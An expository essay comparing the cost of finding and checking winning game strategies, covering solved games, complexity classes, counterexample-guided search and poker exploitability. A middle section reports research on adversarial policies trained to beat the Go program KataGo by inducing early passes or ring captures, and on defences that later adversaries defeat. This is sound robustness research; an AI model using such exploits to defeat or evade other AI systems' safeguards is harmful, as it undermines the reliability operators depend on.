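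In each round, the searcher picks any set of at most *C*₁ results that would prove a win and is consistent with everything she has read, then reads the results in it that she hasn't seen yet. If they all come out as that proof requires, she has proved a win. Otherwise, every proof of a loss that is still possible now has at least one fewer unread result, because it must contradict the proof she picked on at least one result she hadn't read before this round. If it didn't, both proofs could be correct at once. After at most *C*₀ rounds, no unread result can change the answer.

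The bound counts only the results she reads. It excludes the computation needed to work out which sets would prove a win, even though that could be enormous.

In the haystack, *C*₁ is 1, because opening the drawer with the needle proves that there is one, and *C*₀ is *n*, because proving that there is no needle requires opening every drawer. In a game tree where each side has the same number of turns, both are √*n*. The product is *n* in both cases, which is also the number of drawers or results that a searcher with a fixed rule must examine in the worst case. If both kinds of proof have at most √*n* results, the number of results examined to find an answer can't exceed the square of the number examined to check it, even in the worst case.

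Lovász and Young also prove a converse for questions that treat all *n* results alike, meaning that any result can be moved to any other's place by a rearrangement that leaves the question unchanged. For these questions, *C*₀ × *C*₁ is at least *n*. The haystack and the evenly branching game tree both qualify, so such a game can have very short proofs that White wins only if proofs that she loses are correspondingly long.

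Someone searching through closed drawers can also get lucky and open the right one first, in which case she does no more work than the checker. But the drawers all look the same, whereas a chess position contains a lot of evidence about which moves are good.

### Repeated positions, uneven trees and evaluation functions

Real games differ from these evenly branching trees, and some of the differences change the comparison between searcher and checker.

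In chess, playing three moves in a different order often leads to the same position. A program that stores the positions it has examined can skip the repeats. Plaat and colleagues found that this made the minimal tree about 4 times smaller for chess at a depth of nine turns and 9 times smaller for checkers at fifteen. Othello benefited less, because a single move can flip many discs, so a different order usually gives a different position. A program that checks a plan can skip repeats too, so this saving doesn't favour finding or checking much.

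Repeats make it risky to apply the square-root rule to a count of positions. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, a forum thread from 2025, the user syzygy doubles the square root of that number to get a "very rough" estimate of 4.4 × 10^22 positions for a minimal proof. Richard Delorme replies that most of the 4.8 × 10^44 positions arise only after both players have promoted several pawns, and that without promotions there are about 4 × 10^37. Using that count instead would make the estimate more than 3,000 times smaller. The rule applies to lines of play in an evenly branching tree, but both numbers count positions.

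Uneven branching matters more for the comparison. If White attacks with a series of checks, Black has only a few legal replies to each, and White's strategy tree stays small. A quieter winning move may need a much larger tree. An ordinary alpha-beta search stops at the first move that is good enough, even if another would have been easier to prove. On a small number of test positions, Plaat and colleagues compared the tree from this kind of search with the smallest tree that proves the same value. The alpha-beta tree was 1.16 times larger in chess, 1.5 times larger in Othello and between 4 and 5 times larger in checkers. These searches were shallow, and they expected the difference to grow with depth.

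A planner could therefore save the checker some work by supplying the smallest strategy tree. Finding that tree requires a nearly complete search even without repeated positions, and Plaat and colleagues knew of no practical method when positions repeat. In this respect, an uneven tree widens the gap between planning and checking.

The formulas also assume exactly two players. Korf found in *Multi-player Alpha-beta Pruning* that with three or more players, only shallow cutoffs are possible, and that on average they don't lower the effective number of moves per turn in deep searches.

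Most game programs stop searching after a fixed number of turns and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning from features such as the pieces left on the board. With 35 moves per turn, a checker who trusts these estimates after four turns examines 1,225 positions, instead of 1,500,625 after eight. A perfect evaluation function would make further search unnecessary, but with an imperfect one the checker has confirmed only that White's position looks good after four turns. To prove that White wins, she has to follow every line to the end of the game or to a position whose result is already known.

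## What have solved games shown about the cost of finding and of checking?

Researchers have completed proofs of this kind for several whole games, including checkers, Othello and the chess variant losing chess. The records of these proofs show how much work it took to find a strategy, how much of the result the researchers stored, and how much of the search a checker has to repeat.

Game researchers distinguish three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result with best play but gives no strategy. Nash's argument about Hex is ultra-weak, because nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise.

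If the game is a draw, a weak solution needs two strategies, one for each player. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013), about chess on a 5 × 5 board, calls these strategies oracles. White's oracle has an answer to every move by Black but doesn't cover alternatives to White's own moves.

A strong solution also has to cover positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes. In Connect Four, this brings the total to about 4.5 trillion positions. According to *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024), a weak solution can cover just 96 million if the search always tries the best move first.

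### Checkers

In 2007, a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had weakly solved checkers, which is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The team listed every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and worked backwards from finished games to find the result of each. They also searched forwards from the start until each line reached one of those positions. Captures are compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly and most lines don't have to go far.

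The forward search consisted of about 15 million smaller searches, each covering roughly ten million positions. The team then removed everything the proof didn't need, leaving a tree of 3.3 million positions. Someone who knew the right moves in advance could therefore have skipped most of the 15 million searches.

The team stored a tree of about 10^7 positions. The tree stops well before the endgame databases begin, so it isn't a full strategy tree. Storing every line down to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes, which the team didn't have. When a user reaches the end of a stored line, a program has to search the rest again, which takes about two minutes. At that speed, one processor would take about 13 years to go through the 3.3 million positions of the pruned tree. The checker would also have to trust the 237-gigabyte databases or recompute them.

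The team compared the main lines with human analysis, and independent researchers verified some of the computations. The team also argued that a wrong result 40 turns into the game would almost certainly not change the result at the start.

In 2014 the mathematician Timothy Chow asked on a mailing list whether a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, could confirm that checkers is a draw. Chow (2014), in *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*, suspected that the proof might be too long to write down, even on disk. In a message that Dowd (2014) quotes in the same discussion, Chow roughly estimated the computing time at a billion hours. He allowed two minutes for each of the ten million stored positions, then multiplied by 3,000 because one method of formal checking had turned out to be about 3,000 times slower than ordinary code. The estimate he had heard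 for Flyspeck, the project to verify a famous proof about packing spheres, was 10,000 hours.

Chow first thought that the difficulty might come from the PSPACE character of games, but by the end of the discussion he considered this "probably not directly relevant". Other results, such as a proof that some combinatorial structure doesn't exist, present the same difficulty even though they involve no opponent. Chow concluded that verifying a proof of this kind may take about as much effort as discovering it, because there may be no exponentially shorter certificate. He worried that people would stop repeating such long checks and that errors would then go unnoticed. Urban (2014), a researcher in automated reasoning, replied that nobody claims complete certainty for machine-checked proofs, but that the chance of a random hardware error certifying a false one becomes "astronomically low" when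 the check is repeated.

### Losing chess

In losing chess, also called antichess, players must capture when they can, and a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move. In *Losing Chess*, Watkins describes a proof that White wins by opening with 1. e3, which moves the king's pawn one square. Since White wins, the proof needs only one strategy, a strategy for White.

The proof has 863,301,867 positions, plus about 66 million pointers for positions that arise in more than one way, and takes up 1.3 gigabytes when compressed. It is very close to a full strategy tree with repeated positions merged. Each line ends when White has won or only four pieces remain. For four-piece positions, the checker looks up the result in a 400-megabyte set of endgame tables. Compulsory captures keep the proof small, because Black has only one legal move in about 87% of the positions where it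 is his turn.

Watkins searched about 10^16 positions to find this proof, roughly ten million times as many as it contains. The search took 200 to 300 years of processor time. A verifier running at the speed of his search program, about two million positions per second, could check the whole proof on one processor in around seven minutes.

Most of the difference comes from wrong guesses about White's moves. In one line of the defence 1... b6, Watkins spent 14 months trying to make White's fifth move h3 work. He then tried a different pawn move, a5, followed by a queen sacrifice. *Losing Chess*, the project's web page, reports that with this change the proof took only a few hours on 128 processor cores. The proof's size, 2.6 million positions or about 0.3% of the total, doesn't reflect how hard it was to find.

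Watkins estimated that about 0.5% of his individual searches for losing chess contributed to the final proof, compared with perhaps a third for checkers. He suspected the difference arose because checkers is a draw and losing chess is a win, but he didn't test this.

Watkins published the proof together with a program that verifies it. For each position, a verifier has to confirm that White's move is legal, that no Black reply is missing, and that every line ends in a win. It also has to look for loops. If White's win in position A depends on reaching B, and the win in B depends on returning to A, the argument is circular. *Page for 1. e3 c5*, Watkins's notes on one defence, mentions ten loops that the verifier found in part of the proof and that he still had to resolve. The notes also show the verifier loading a file of 228,501,054 positions using less than five gigabytes of memory, but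 they don't give its running time.

The verifier relies on the endgame tables, and some of them were wrong. In April 2019, Anatoli Shmarlouski pointed out a position with two pawns on each side that the tables listed as a win for White, although White had no winning move. The error involved positions where either of two pawns could make a special capture called *en passant*. It affected 40 positions in the proof, and Watkins had to publish corrected tables and a revised proof. The result still held, but a checker using the original tables would have approved a faulty proof.

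Formally verifying the tables could catch such mistakes if the formal rules are right. Leslie-Hurd warns in *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* that formal verification gives strong evidence about a mathematical model, which may not match the real thing. If the model's rules also mishandled the double *en passant*, the tables would still pass verification.

Watkins's proof ignores the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some of its wins would be draws under that rule. A later project looked for faster wins. *Antichess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, presents a solution in which White wins in fewer than 80 moves with the rule in force. Its contributors worked out every line to the last move for fifteen of Black's twenty replies. For the five hardest, they stopped where a chess engine reported a forced win, so anyone checking the solution has to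 trust the engine or repeat its searches.

The number of positions needed depends on Black's reply. It is 19 after 1... d6 and almost 30 million after 1... Nc6. A shorter win can also require a larger proof. After 1... c6, White can win within 59 moves using a strategy of about 2 million positions, or within 36 using one of about 8 million.

The post's author hasn't seen anyone master Watkins's solution in the roughly ten years since it appeared. Some players avoid it because it often leads to positions where one move wins and every other move loses. They prefer openings that may not win against perfect play but are easier to handle.

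### Othello

Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that standard 8 × 8 Othello is a draw. The game has about 10^28 positions, far more than checkers.

An Othello game starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as the same, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, estimate the score of each. From these he chose 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To prove the predictions, he continued to positions with 36 empty squares and had Edax solve 1,505,367,525 of them exactly. When a result differed from its estimate, he recalculated which positions the proof needed and solved the new ones.

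Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years to do this. Much of the work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. A proof has to cover these positions too, because the lead is only an estimate.

Takizawa's never-losing player is a policy that looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then lets Edax calculate the rest. The table lists the positions Edax solved and their results, but not the lines of play below them, so anyone who doesn't trust those results has to solve the positions again. Takizawa notes that verification could use a narrower search, which only has to confirm that a score lies above or below a given value, but it would still be a huge computation. He considers the result nearly indisputable because most of the calculations ran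 on machines with error-correcting memory, and he released the software so that others can repeat the work.

| Game | Positions in the game | Positions searched to find the solution | Stored result | Work left for a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | About 10^14, plus 3.9 × 10^13 in the databases | About 10^7 positions and 237 GB of databases | Search again below the stored positions |
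| Losing chess | Watkins gives no figure | About 10^16 | 863,301,867 positions and 400 MB of endgame tables | Go through the stored positions once |
| Othello | About 10^28 | About 1.5 × 10^18 | Results for 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares | Solve those positions again |

The searches for checkers and Othello visited only a tiny fraction of the positions in each game, and the stored results are smaller still. A small file can still be hard to check. Takizawa's table has fewer than twice as many positions as Watkins's proof, but each entry is the result of a search of about a billion positions on average. Watkins's checker has to do almost no searching because the proof already contains White's moves and all of Black's replies.

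### A guide for playing and a proof that it is best

A weak solution doesn't have to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If the opponent blunders in Othello, Takizawa's program might draw a game it could have won. He later defined "semi-strong" solving to address this. A semi-strong solution gives the exact result and a best move in every position that can arise when one player always chooses the best move and the other plays anything.

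Takizawa computed such a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, where the aim was to win by as many discs as possible. Of the 42,987,234,221 positions it covers, only 97,252,321, about 0.23%, belong to the guide that a player needs, and the rest serve only to prove that the guide is right.

Suppose that Black makes a mistake and, according to the guide, White can now win by exactly 10 discs. A checker can confirm that White wins by at least 10 by following the guide's moves against every Black reply, and all of those positions are in the guide. To confirm that White can't win by more than 10, the checker has to show that for every White move the guide rejects, Black has a defence that keeps White's margin to 10 discs or fewer whatever she plays next. Someone who plays White from the guide never needs to know those defences, because she never makes the rejected moves.

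The guide alone proves the result from the starting position, because it contains a strategy for each player. The extra 43 billion positions are there to show that a player who follows the guide also takes full advantage of every mistake the opponent makes.

In Connect Four the proportions are reversed, with about 342 million positions in the guide and about 157 million in the additional proof. Takizawa counted only wins, draws and losses, so once the guide shows a win, no other move can do better and the rejected moves don't need to be examined. He also used existing results to try the best move first at every turn, which made the additional proof smaller.

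Playing for the best possible score can even make a proof smaller. Takizawa also ran an ordinary alpha-beta search to establish only the result of 6 × 6 Othello from the starting position. It examined 1.34 billion positions, about 14 times as many as the guide contains. An ordinary search accepts any move that is good enough, while the guide always plays the best one. Takizawa conjectures that the best moves leave the opponent with fewer legal replies, so the strategy has fewer branches. All his Othello counts leave out the additional searching needed to find those moves.

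### The games that nobody has solved

These figures come only from games that researchers managed to solve, and some features of those games made them easier to solve. Compulsory captures shorten the search in both checkers and losing chess. In Gardner's minichess, the pawns immediately block or capture one another, and most departures from the main line can be decided quickly. Watkins calls his project a "gamble" that White had a forced win, because he would have had little chance of finishing otherwise.

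Researchers also solve games on smaller boards, or only parts of games. Winands (2008), in *6 × 6 LOA is Solved*, solved Lines of Action on a 6 × 6 board instead of the usual 8 × 8. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* covers a single opening move in a simplified form of chess that a computer at Los Alamos played in 1956.

Standard chess has no solution of any of the three kinds. Takizawa suggests it might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but he thinks this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Nobody knows how large the smallest proof would be.

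## Does checking get easier when the whole strategy is handed over as a program?

The solutions to checkers and Othello both come with a program that plays the game. Suppose someone hands over a similar program for chess and claims that it wins with White from a certain position. The program is a policy, so White has no choices left to make, and checking the claim means finding out whether any choices by Black can prevent the win.

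The policy removes every "there is" from the claim that White can win, which leaves only one quantifier:

*For every* list of replies by Black, the program wins the game in which Black plays those replies.

A critic of a fixed program is in effect solving a one-player puzzle, because he can run the program to see how it answers each of his moves and plan the whole game as a single list. A player looking for a winning plan can't write down her moves in advance, because she doesn't know how her opponent will reply.

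### How hard the puzzle is

Assume first that the game lasts at most polynomially many turns and that the program computes each move in polynomial time. If the policy is faulty, some list of Black moves beats it, and that list is a short proof of the fault. A checker can play the list through in polynomial time, so the question "Does this policy win?" is in coNP.

Checking a policy is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. Suppose Black writes one digit per turn into a Sudoku grid, White can only pass, and Black wins if the finished grid obeys the rules. White's only policy is to pass, which guarantees a win exactly when the Sudoku has no solution. Deciding whether a Sudoku of any size has a solution is NP-complete, so checking a policy is coNP-complete.

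Deciding whether White has any winning policy of at most a given length is harder. The claim that she has one uses two quantifiers (there is a policy such that, for every list of replies, it wins), which puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is complete for that level, as we can see from a formula game in which White sets all her variables before Black sets any of his. A winning policy in that game is a list of White's values.

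| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does this policy win? | For every list of replies | coNP-complete |
| Is there a winning policy of at most this length? | There is a policy such that for every list of replies | Complete for the second level |
| Can White win at all? | There is a move such that for every reply there is a move... | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a policy is therefore easier than finding one or deciding who wins, unless some of these classes are equal. But it is still a search, because the obvious way to check a policy is to play it against every possible list of replies, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any coNP-complete problem.

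Without a time limit on the program, checking a strategy can be as hard as finding one. "Search the whole game tree and play a winning move if there is one" is a complete one-sentence policy for chess. It wins exactly when White can force a win, so checking it means solving the position, and the planner has done none of that search in advance.

Some won positions probably have no policy that is both short and fast. If every won position had a policy of polynomial length and running time, the last two questions in the table would always have the same answer. PSPACE would then equal the second level of the hierarchy, which most theorists don't believe. In a position without such a policy, a planner who knows how to win might have no policy to hand over that a checker could run in reasonable time.

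### Games that can last exponentially long

In generalised chess, a game can last for exponentially many turns. Once White's policy is fixed, only Black has choices to make, so checking the policy becomes a one-player search through a huge network of positions, as in the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. This check is PSPACE-complete, whereas deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete. A single line of play is still enough to refute a faulty policy. That line may be too long to write down, but the checker can follow it move by move, storing only the current position and a counter.

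For these games, deciding whether a short winning policy exists is also in PSPACE. A computer can generate and check every program of the permitted length in turn, reusing the same memory for each. This may take exponentially many checks, but PSPACE limits only memory. Nobody has proved that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, so we don't know for certain that having the policy makes the worst case easier.

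Engineers who design hardware and software face a similar pair of problems. Suppose two people share a printer, and its controller must eventually grant every request without ever granting two at once. In model checking, a computer checks whether an existing controller meets these requirements for every possible sequence of requests. In reactive synthesis, the computer gets only the requirements and must construct a controller that meets them. Synthesis is a game in which the controller plays against whoever sends the requests.

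Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The difference between checking and finding doesn't depend on a conjecture here, because any problem in PSPACE can be solved in singly exponential time. However, some short lists of requirements can be met only by controllers with a doubly exponential number of internal states, which take a long time to check because they are so large.

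### One game against the program, or a whole counter-strategy

A critic can refute a policy by showing one game it loses, but needs a counter-strategy to refute a single move, and the difference in size grows quickly with the length of the game. Suppose a game lasts eight turns, four per player, with 35 legal moves at each. One game of eight moves is enough to refute White's policy. To refute her first move, the critic has to answer everything she might do on her three remaining turns, so the counter-strategy has 35³ = 42,875 lines of play.

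Once a critic has found a flaw in a policy, the flaw is easy to prove, because anyone can replay the game and see that the program lost. If the critic has found nothing, he may have missed the one list of replies that beats the program, so his failure doesn't prove the policy is sound unless he checked every list.

When a program chooses its moves partly at random, one lost game still refutes the claim that it always wins, but the critic may not be able to reproduce that game. To refute the weaker claim that the program does well on average, the critic needs a counter-strategy that beats it over many games.

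### Learning from refutations

Refutations can also help the planner find a better policy. In counterexample-guided search, a proposer and a refuter take turns:

1. The proposer suggests a policy that succeeds against every reply on a list, which is empty at first.
2. The refuter looks for a reply that defeats the policy. If there is none, the policy wins and the search is over.
3. Otherwise, the new reply joins the list and the proposer tries again. If no policy succeeds against the whole list, then no winning policy exists.

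The original problem, finding a policy that works against every reply, has two quantifiers. The refuter's problem has only one ("there is a reply that defeats this policy"). The proposer's problem also has only one, because the list of replies is finite and he can test a policy against each reply on it.

The formula game from earlier shows how this works. White chooses *x*, Black chooses *y*, White chooses *z*, and White needs all three brackets to be true:

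(*x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*)

A policy for White consists of a value of *x* and, for each possible *y*, a value of *z*. There are eight such policies, and only one wins.

| Round | Proposed policy | Black's refutation | Policies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 0, *z* = 0 | *y* = 0 | 2 |
| 2 | *x* = 1, *z* = 0 | *y* = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | *x* = 1, *z* copies *y* | None | 1 |

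The first refutation eliminates six of the eight policies, because all six lose to the same reply. The method works well when many bad policies share a weakness. If each bad policy had a different weakness, every refutation would eliminate only one of them, and the proposer would do no better than trying them all.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured the benefit on a small program-repair task. Each program takes four or eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. Every combination uses AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of the two values is true). A search procedure must find operators that make the program give the right output for every setting of the inputs. It can submit a candidate to a verifier, which accepts it or returns a setting on which it fails, along with the correct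 output. The program must be right for every setting, just as a strategy must work against every reply, although this task has no opponent.

Lu compared two procedures that went through the candidates in the same order. One submitted every candidate to the verifier. The other first tested each candidate against the counterexamples it had already received, and submitted only the candidates that passed. With eight inputs and all seven operators open to change, there were 2,187 possible programs. The first procedure called the verifier 1,094 times on average to find the right one. The second called it 10.42 times on average and never more than 35. With four inputs, the averages were 14 and 4.27.

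These numbers are about what one would expect if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining programs, since it takes about eleven halvings to get from 2,187 to one. But Lu warns that the drop in verifier calls is not an equal saving in computation. The second procedure still examines every candidate up to the first correct one, and the count of verifier calls doesn't include the work of testing candidates against old counterexamples. The experiment also constructed the full set of candidates in advance. Counterexamples save the most when each verifier call takes a lot of computation, as it would if it had to search a large game tree.

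### Finding a hole in a superhuman Go program

Nobody can exhaustively check a Go program's policy, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions. The strongest publicly available program in 2022 was KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search of the moves ahead. Its developer released it in 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games.

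Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, an adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When searching ahead, an ordinary Go program considers the moves that a strong opponent might choose, but the adversary took its opponent's moves from KataGo's own network. Because KataGo was a fixed policy, the game was something close to a one-player puzzle for the adversary.

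The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so that the game ended while the adversary was ahead on points under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

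A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and sometimes the estimate doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which was searching 4,096 steps per move, enough to play much better than any human. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. This was about 14.0% of the computation used to train KataGo.

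More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. That much search takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

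As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the roughly three years since KataGo's release. KataGo had played a huge number of games in that time, against itself and people, but those games tested only the lines its opponents chose. Opponents trying to play good Go have little reason to use a strategy that loses to an amateur.

### Patching the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training. Within months the original adversary almost never won, even against versions that searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against a version from May 2023, again at 4,096 steps per move.

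Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which works up from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

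New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | Adversary's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions | 91% at 512 search steps per move | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 steps per move | Less than 5% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 steps per move | Not stated |

The adversary in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. This weakness doesn't involve rings. Another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against a newer version of KataGo, from May 2024, at 65,536 steps per move.

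The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary in the second row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps per move. A different adversary, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, won 42% when the defender searched 65,536 steps per move.

The nine rounds resemble counterexample-guided search, with neural networks as proposer and refuter. In Lu's experiment, the proposer never submits a program that fails on an old counterexample, and each counterexample eliminates many programs at once. Training a network on games it lost guarantees neither of these things. In most rounds the defended KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time, but it rarely reached 100%. It also generalised badly, and had to learn to handle each new attack separately even though most were variations on the ring that a human would find minor.

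Tseng and colleagues also report that the attacking side of the contest, which had to find the refutations, took 18 times as much computation as the defending side. They conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They also suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, though nobody knows how large that collection would have to be.

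Later work has made some progress against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates between the two types of layer. On 24 games from the cyclic adversary, it reduced the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But this test used a fixed attack, which is easier to resist than an adversary trained to beat the network, and we don't know from it how the network would do against such an adversary.

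Both Go papers suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might produce more robust programs than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in the video game Street Fighter. The resulting policies were harder to exploit than those from ordinary single-player training, but a program trained to exploit them still learned to win more than half of its games against the policies from every method tested.

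In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he started each game with a two-stone advantage, and computer analysis put his chance of winning the deciding game at 99% before the first move. Losing from such a position isn't evidence of a flaw in KataGo's policy, since a perfect player might have lost too. Even with his advantage, Shin lost one game, whereas an expert who knew the cyclic attack could give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones and win.

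### Measuring the worst case in poker

Game theorists measure the size of such holes by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses to a best response, relative to optimal play. A best response is the reply that does the most damage to the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a program that plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each is to always play paper. Paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the program's exploitability is 0.1 wins per game. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

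Any opponent that beats a program gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. An upper bound requires the best response, or a proof that no opponent can gain more than a certain amount against the program. The Go adversaries provide only lower bounds.

In some games, computers can calculate the best response exactly. Poker players hide their cards and have to vary their play, but an opponent who knows the program's fixed policy can work out from the bets so far how likely the program is to hold each hand. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game and, for each hand the opponent might hold, picks the action with the best average result.

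In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used exact best responses to show that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program's exploitability was just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Even someone who played the best response for twelve hours a day over a seventy-year lifetime couldn't be confident of finishing ahead. Finding the policy took more than 1,500 passes through the game, while computing an exact best response takes roughly one. Checking the policy therefore took much less computation than finding it, but still had to cover the whole game.

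No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is too large for this calculation. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response, a test that needs less computation. It tracks the hands the program might hold, but considers only a few bet sizes and assumes that nobody will bet again after the current decision. Even this crude opponent won more than three big blinds per hand from leading programs in the annual computer poker competition, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. These programs had done well against one another for years without any sign of losses on that scale.

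The same test then failed to win anything from DeepStack, a newer program that beat professional players. This was encouraging, but local best response is only one opponent, and a better one might have found a weakness it missed. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary that relied on early passes, but the cyclic adversary then beat it. To rule out a weakness, a checker has to cover every reply, either by searching them all or by proving something that holds for all of them.

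## When can a short proof cover every reply at once?

A checker doesn't have to try every reply if the game has some regularity that a proof can use. In Nim with two equal heaps, for example, the second player wins by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other heap. Bouton's *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901) gives a rule that works for any number of heaps of any size, and proves it in about two pages.

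### Nim and the exclusive-or rule

The rule uses binary notation. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 tokens, the digits are:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the exclusive or (XOR) of the heaps. It has a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under every other column. Here the XOR is 010, which is 2 in decimal.

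A player wins at Nim by always leaving heaps whose XOR is zero, which Bouton called a "safe combination". From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. In binary, the heaps are then 001, 100 and 101, and every column has an even number of 1s.

To see why the rule works, suppose White has just left an XOR of zero. Black has to change exactly one heap, so at least one of that heap's binary digits changes, and the number of 1s in that digit's column goes from even to odd. Black therefore can't leave an XOR of zero.

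White can always make every column even again. She finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, and flips that heap's digit in every odd column. The move is legal because the leftmost digit she flips goes from 1 to 0, which reduces the heap by more than the digits to its right can add back.

An empty table has an XOR of zero, so Black can never empty it. The tokens must run out eventually, so White takes the last one.

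With three heaps of a million tokens, the game has about 10^18 positions, but each heap size has only 20 binary digits. A checker who knows Bouton's theorem can check a move given without a proof by looking at the 20 columns of binary digits.

A policy can also exist before anyone has proved that it works. Bouton reports that in October 1899 Paul E. More told him about a version of Nim in which whoever takes the last token loses. More had a method of play equivalent to Bouton's, but he couldn't prove that it worked.

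### One exchange instead of a whole game

An XOR of zero is an invariant, a property that White can restore after every Black move. In a game of 100 turns, the claim that White can win has up to 100 alternating quantifiers. An invariant replaces that claim with one about a single exchange, that for every position with the property and every Black move, White has a reply that restores the property. The proof must also show that White's first move establishes the property, that Black can't win while it holds, and that play can't go on forever.

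The claim about one exchange can still be hard to check, since a huge number of positions may have the property. Suppose White's answers come from a fast policy, a countdown shows that each exchange brings the win closer, and a computer can quickly test for the property and calculate the countdown. Then one position and one reply are enough to expose a mistake in the proof. Checking the proof is therefore in coNP, even in games like generalised chess, where checking a policy that comes without an invariant is PSPACE-complete.

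Such a mistake refutes the proof but not necessarily the policy, because the position may never come up when the policy is followed. In Nim, we don't need to look for mistakes one position at a time, because the argument about odd and even columns covers every position.

### A prepared answer to every move

In Bridg-It, which David Gale invented in the 1950s, the players draw on two overlapping grids of dots. White links neighbouring white dots to build a chain from left to right, while Black links black dots to build one from top to bottom. Lines may not cross, so each player's links block the other's.

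On a very small board, White has two rows of three dots. The two left dots count as already connected, and so do the two right dots. The middle dots are called "upper" and "lower". White has five useful links: left–upper, upper–right, left–lower, lower–right and upper–lower. Each of Black's useful links blocks exactly one of these.

White starts with left–upper and arranges the other four links in two pairs. Upper–right goes with lower–right, and left–lower goes with upper–lower. Whenever Black blocks one link of a pair, White draws the other. This is a pairing strategy, and it has four possible outcomes:

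| First pair | Second pair | White's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Upper–right | Left–lower | Left–upper–right |
| Upper–right | Upper–lower | Left–upper–right |
| Lower–right | Left–lower | Left–lower–right |
| Lower–right | Upper–lower | Left–upper–lower–right |

The order of Black's moves doesn't matter, so the checker only has to look at these four rows.

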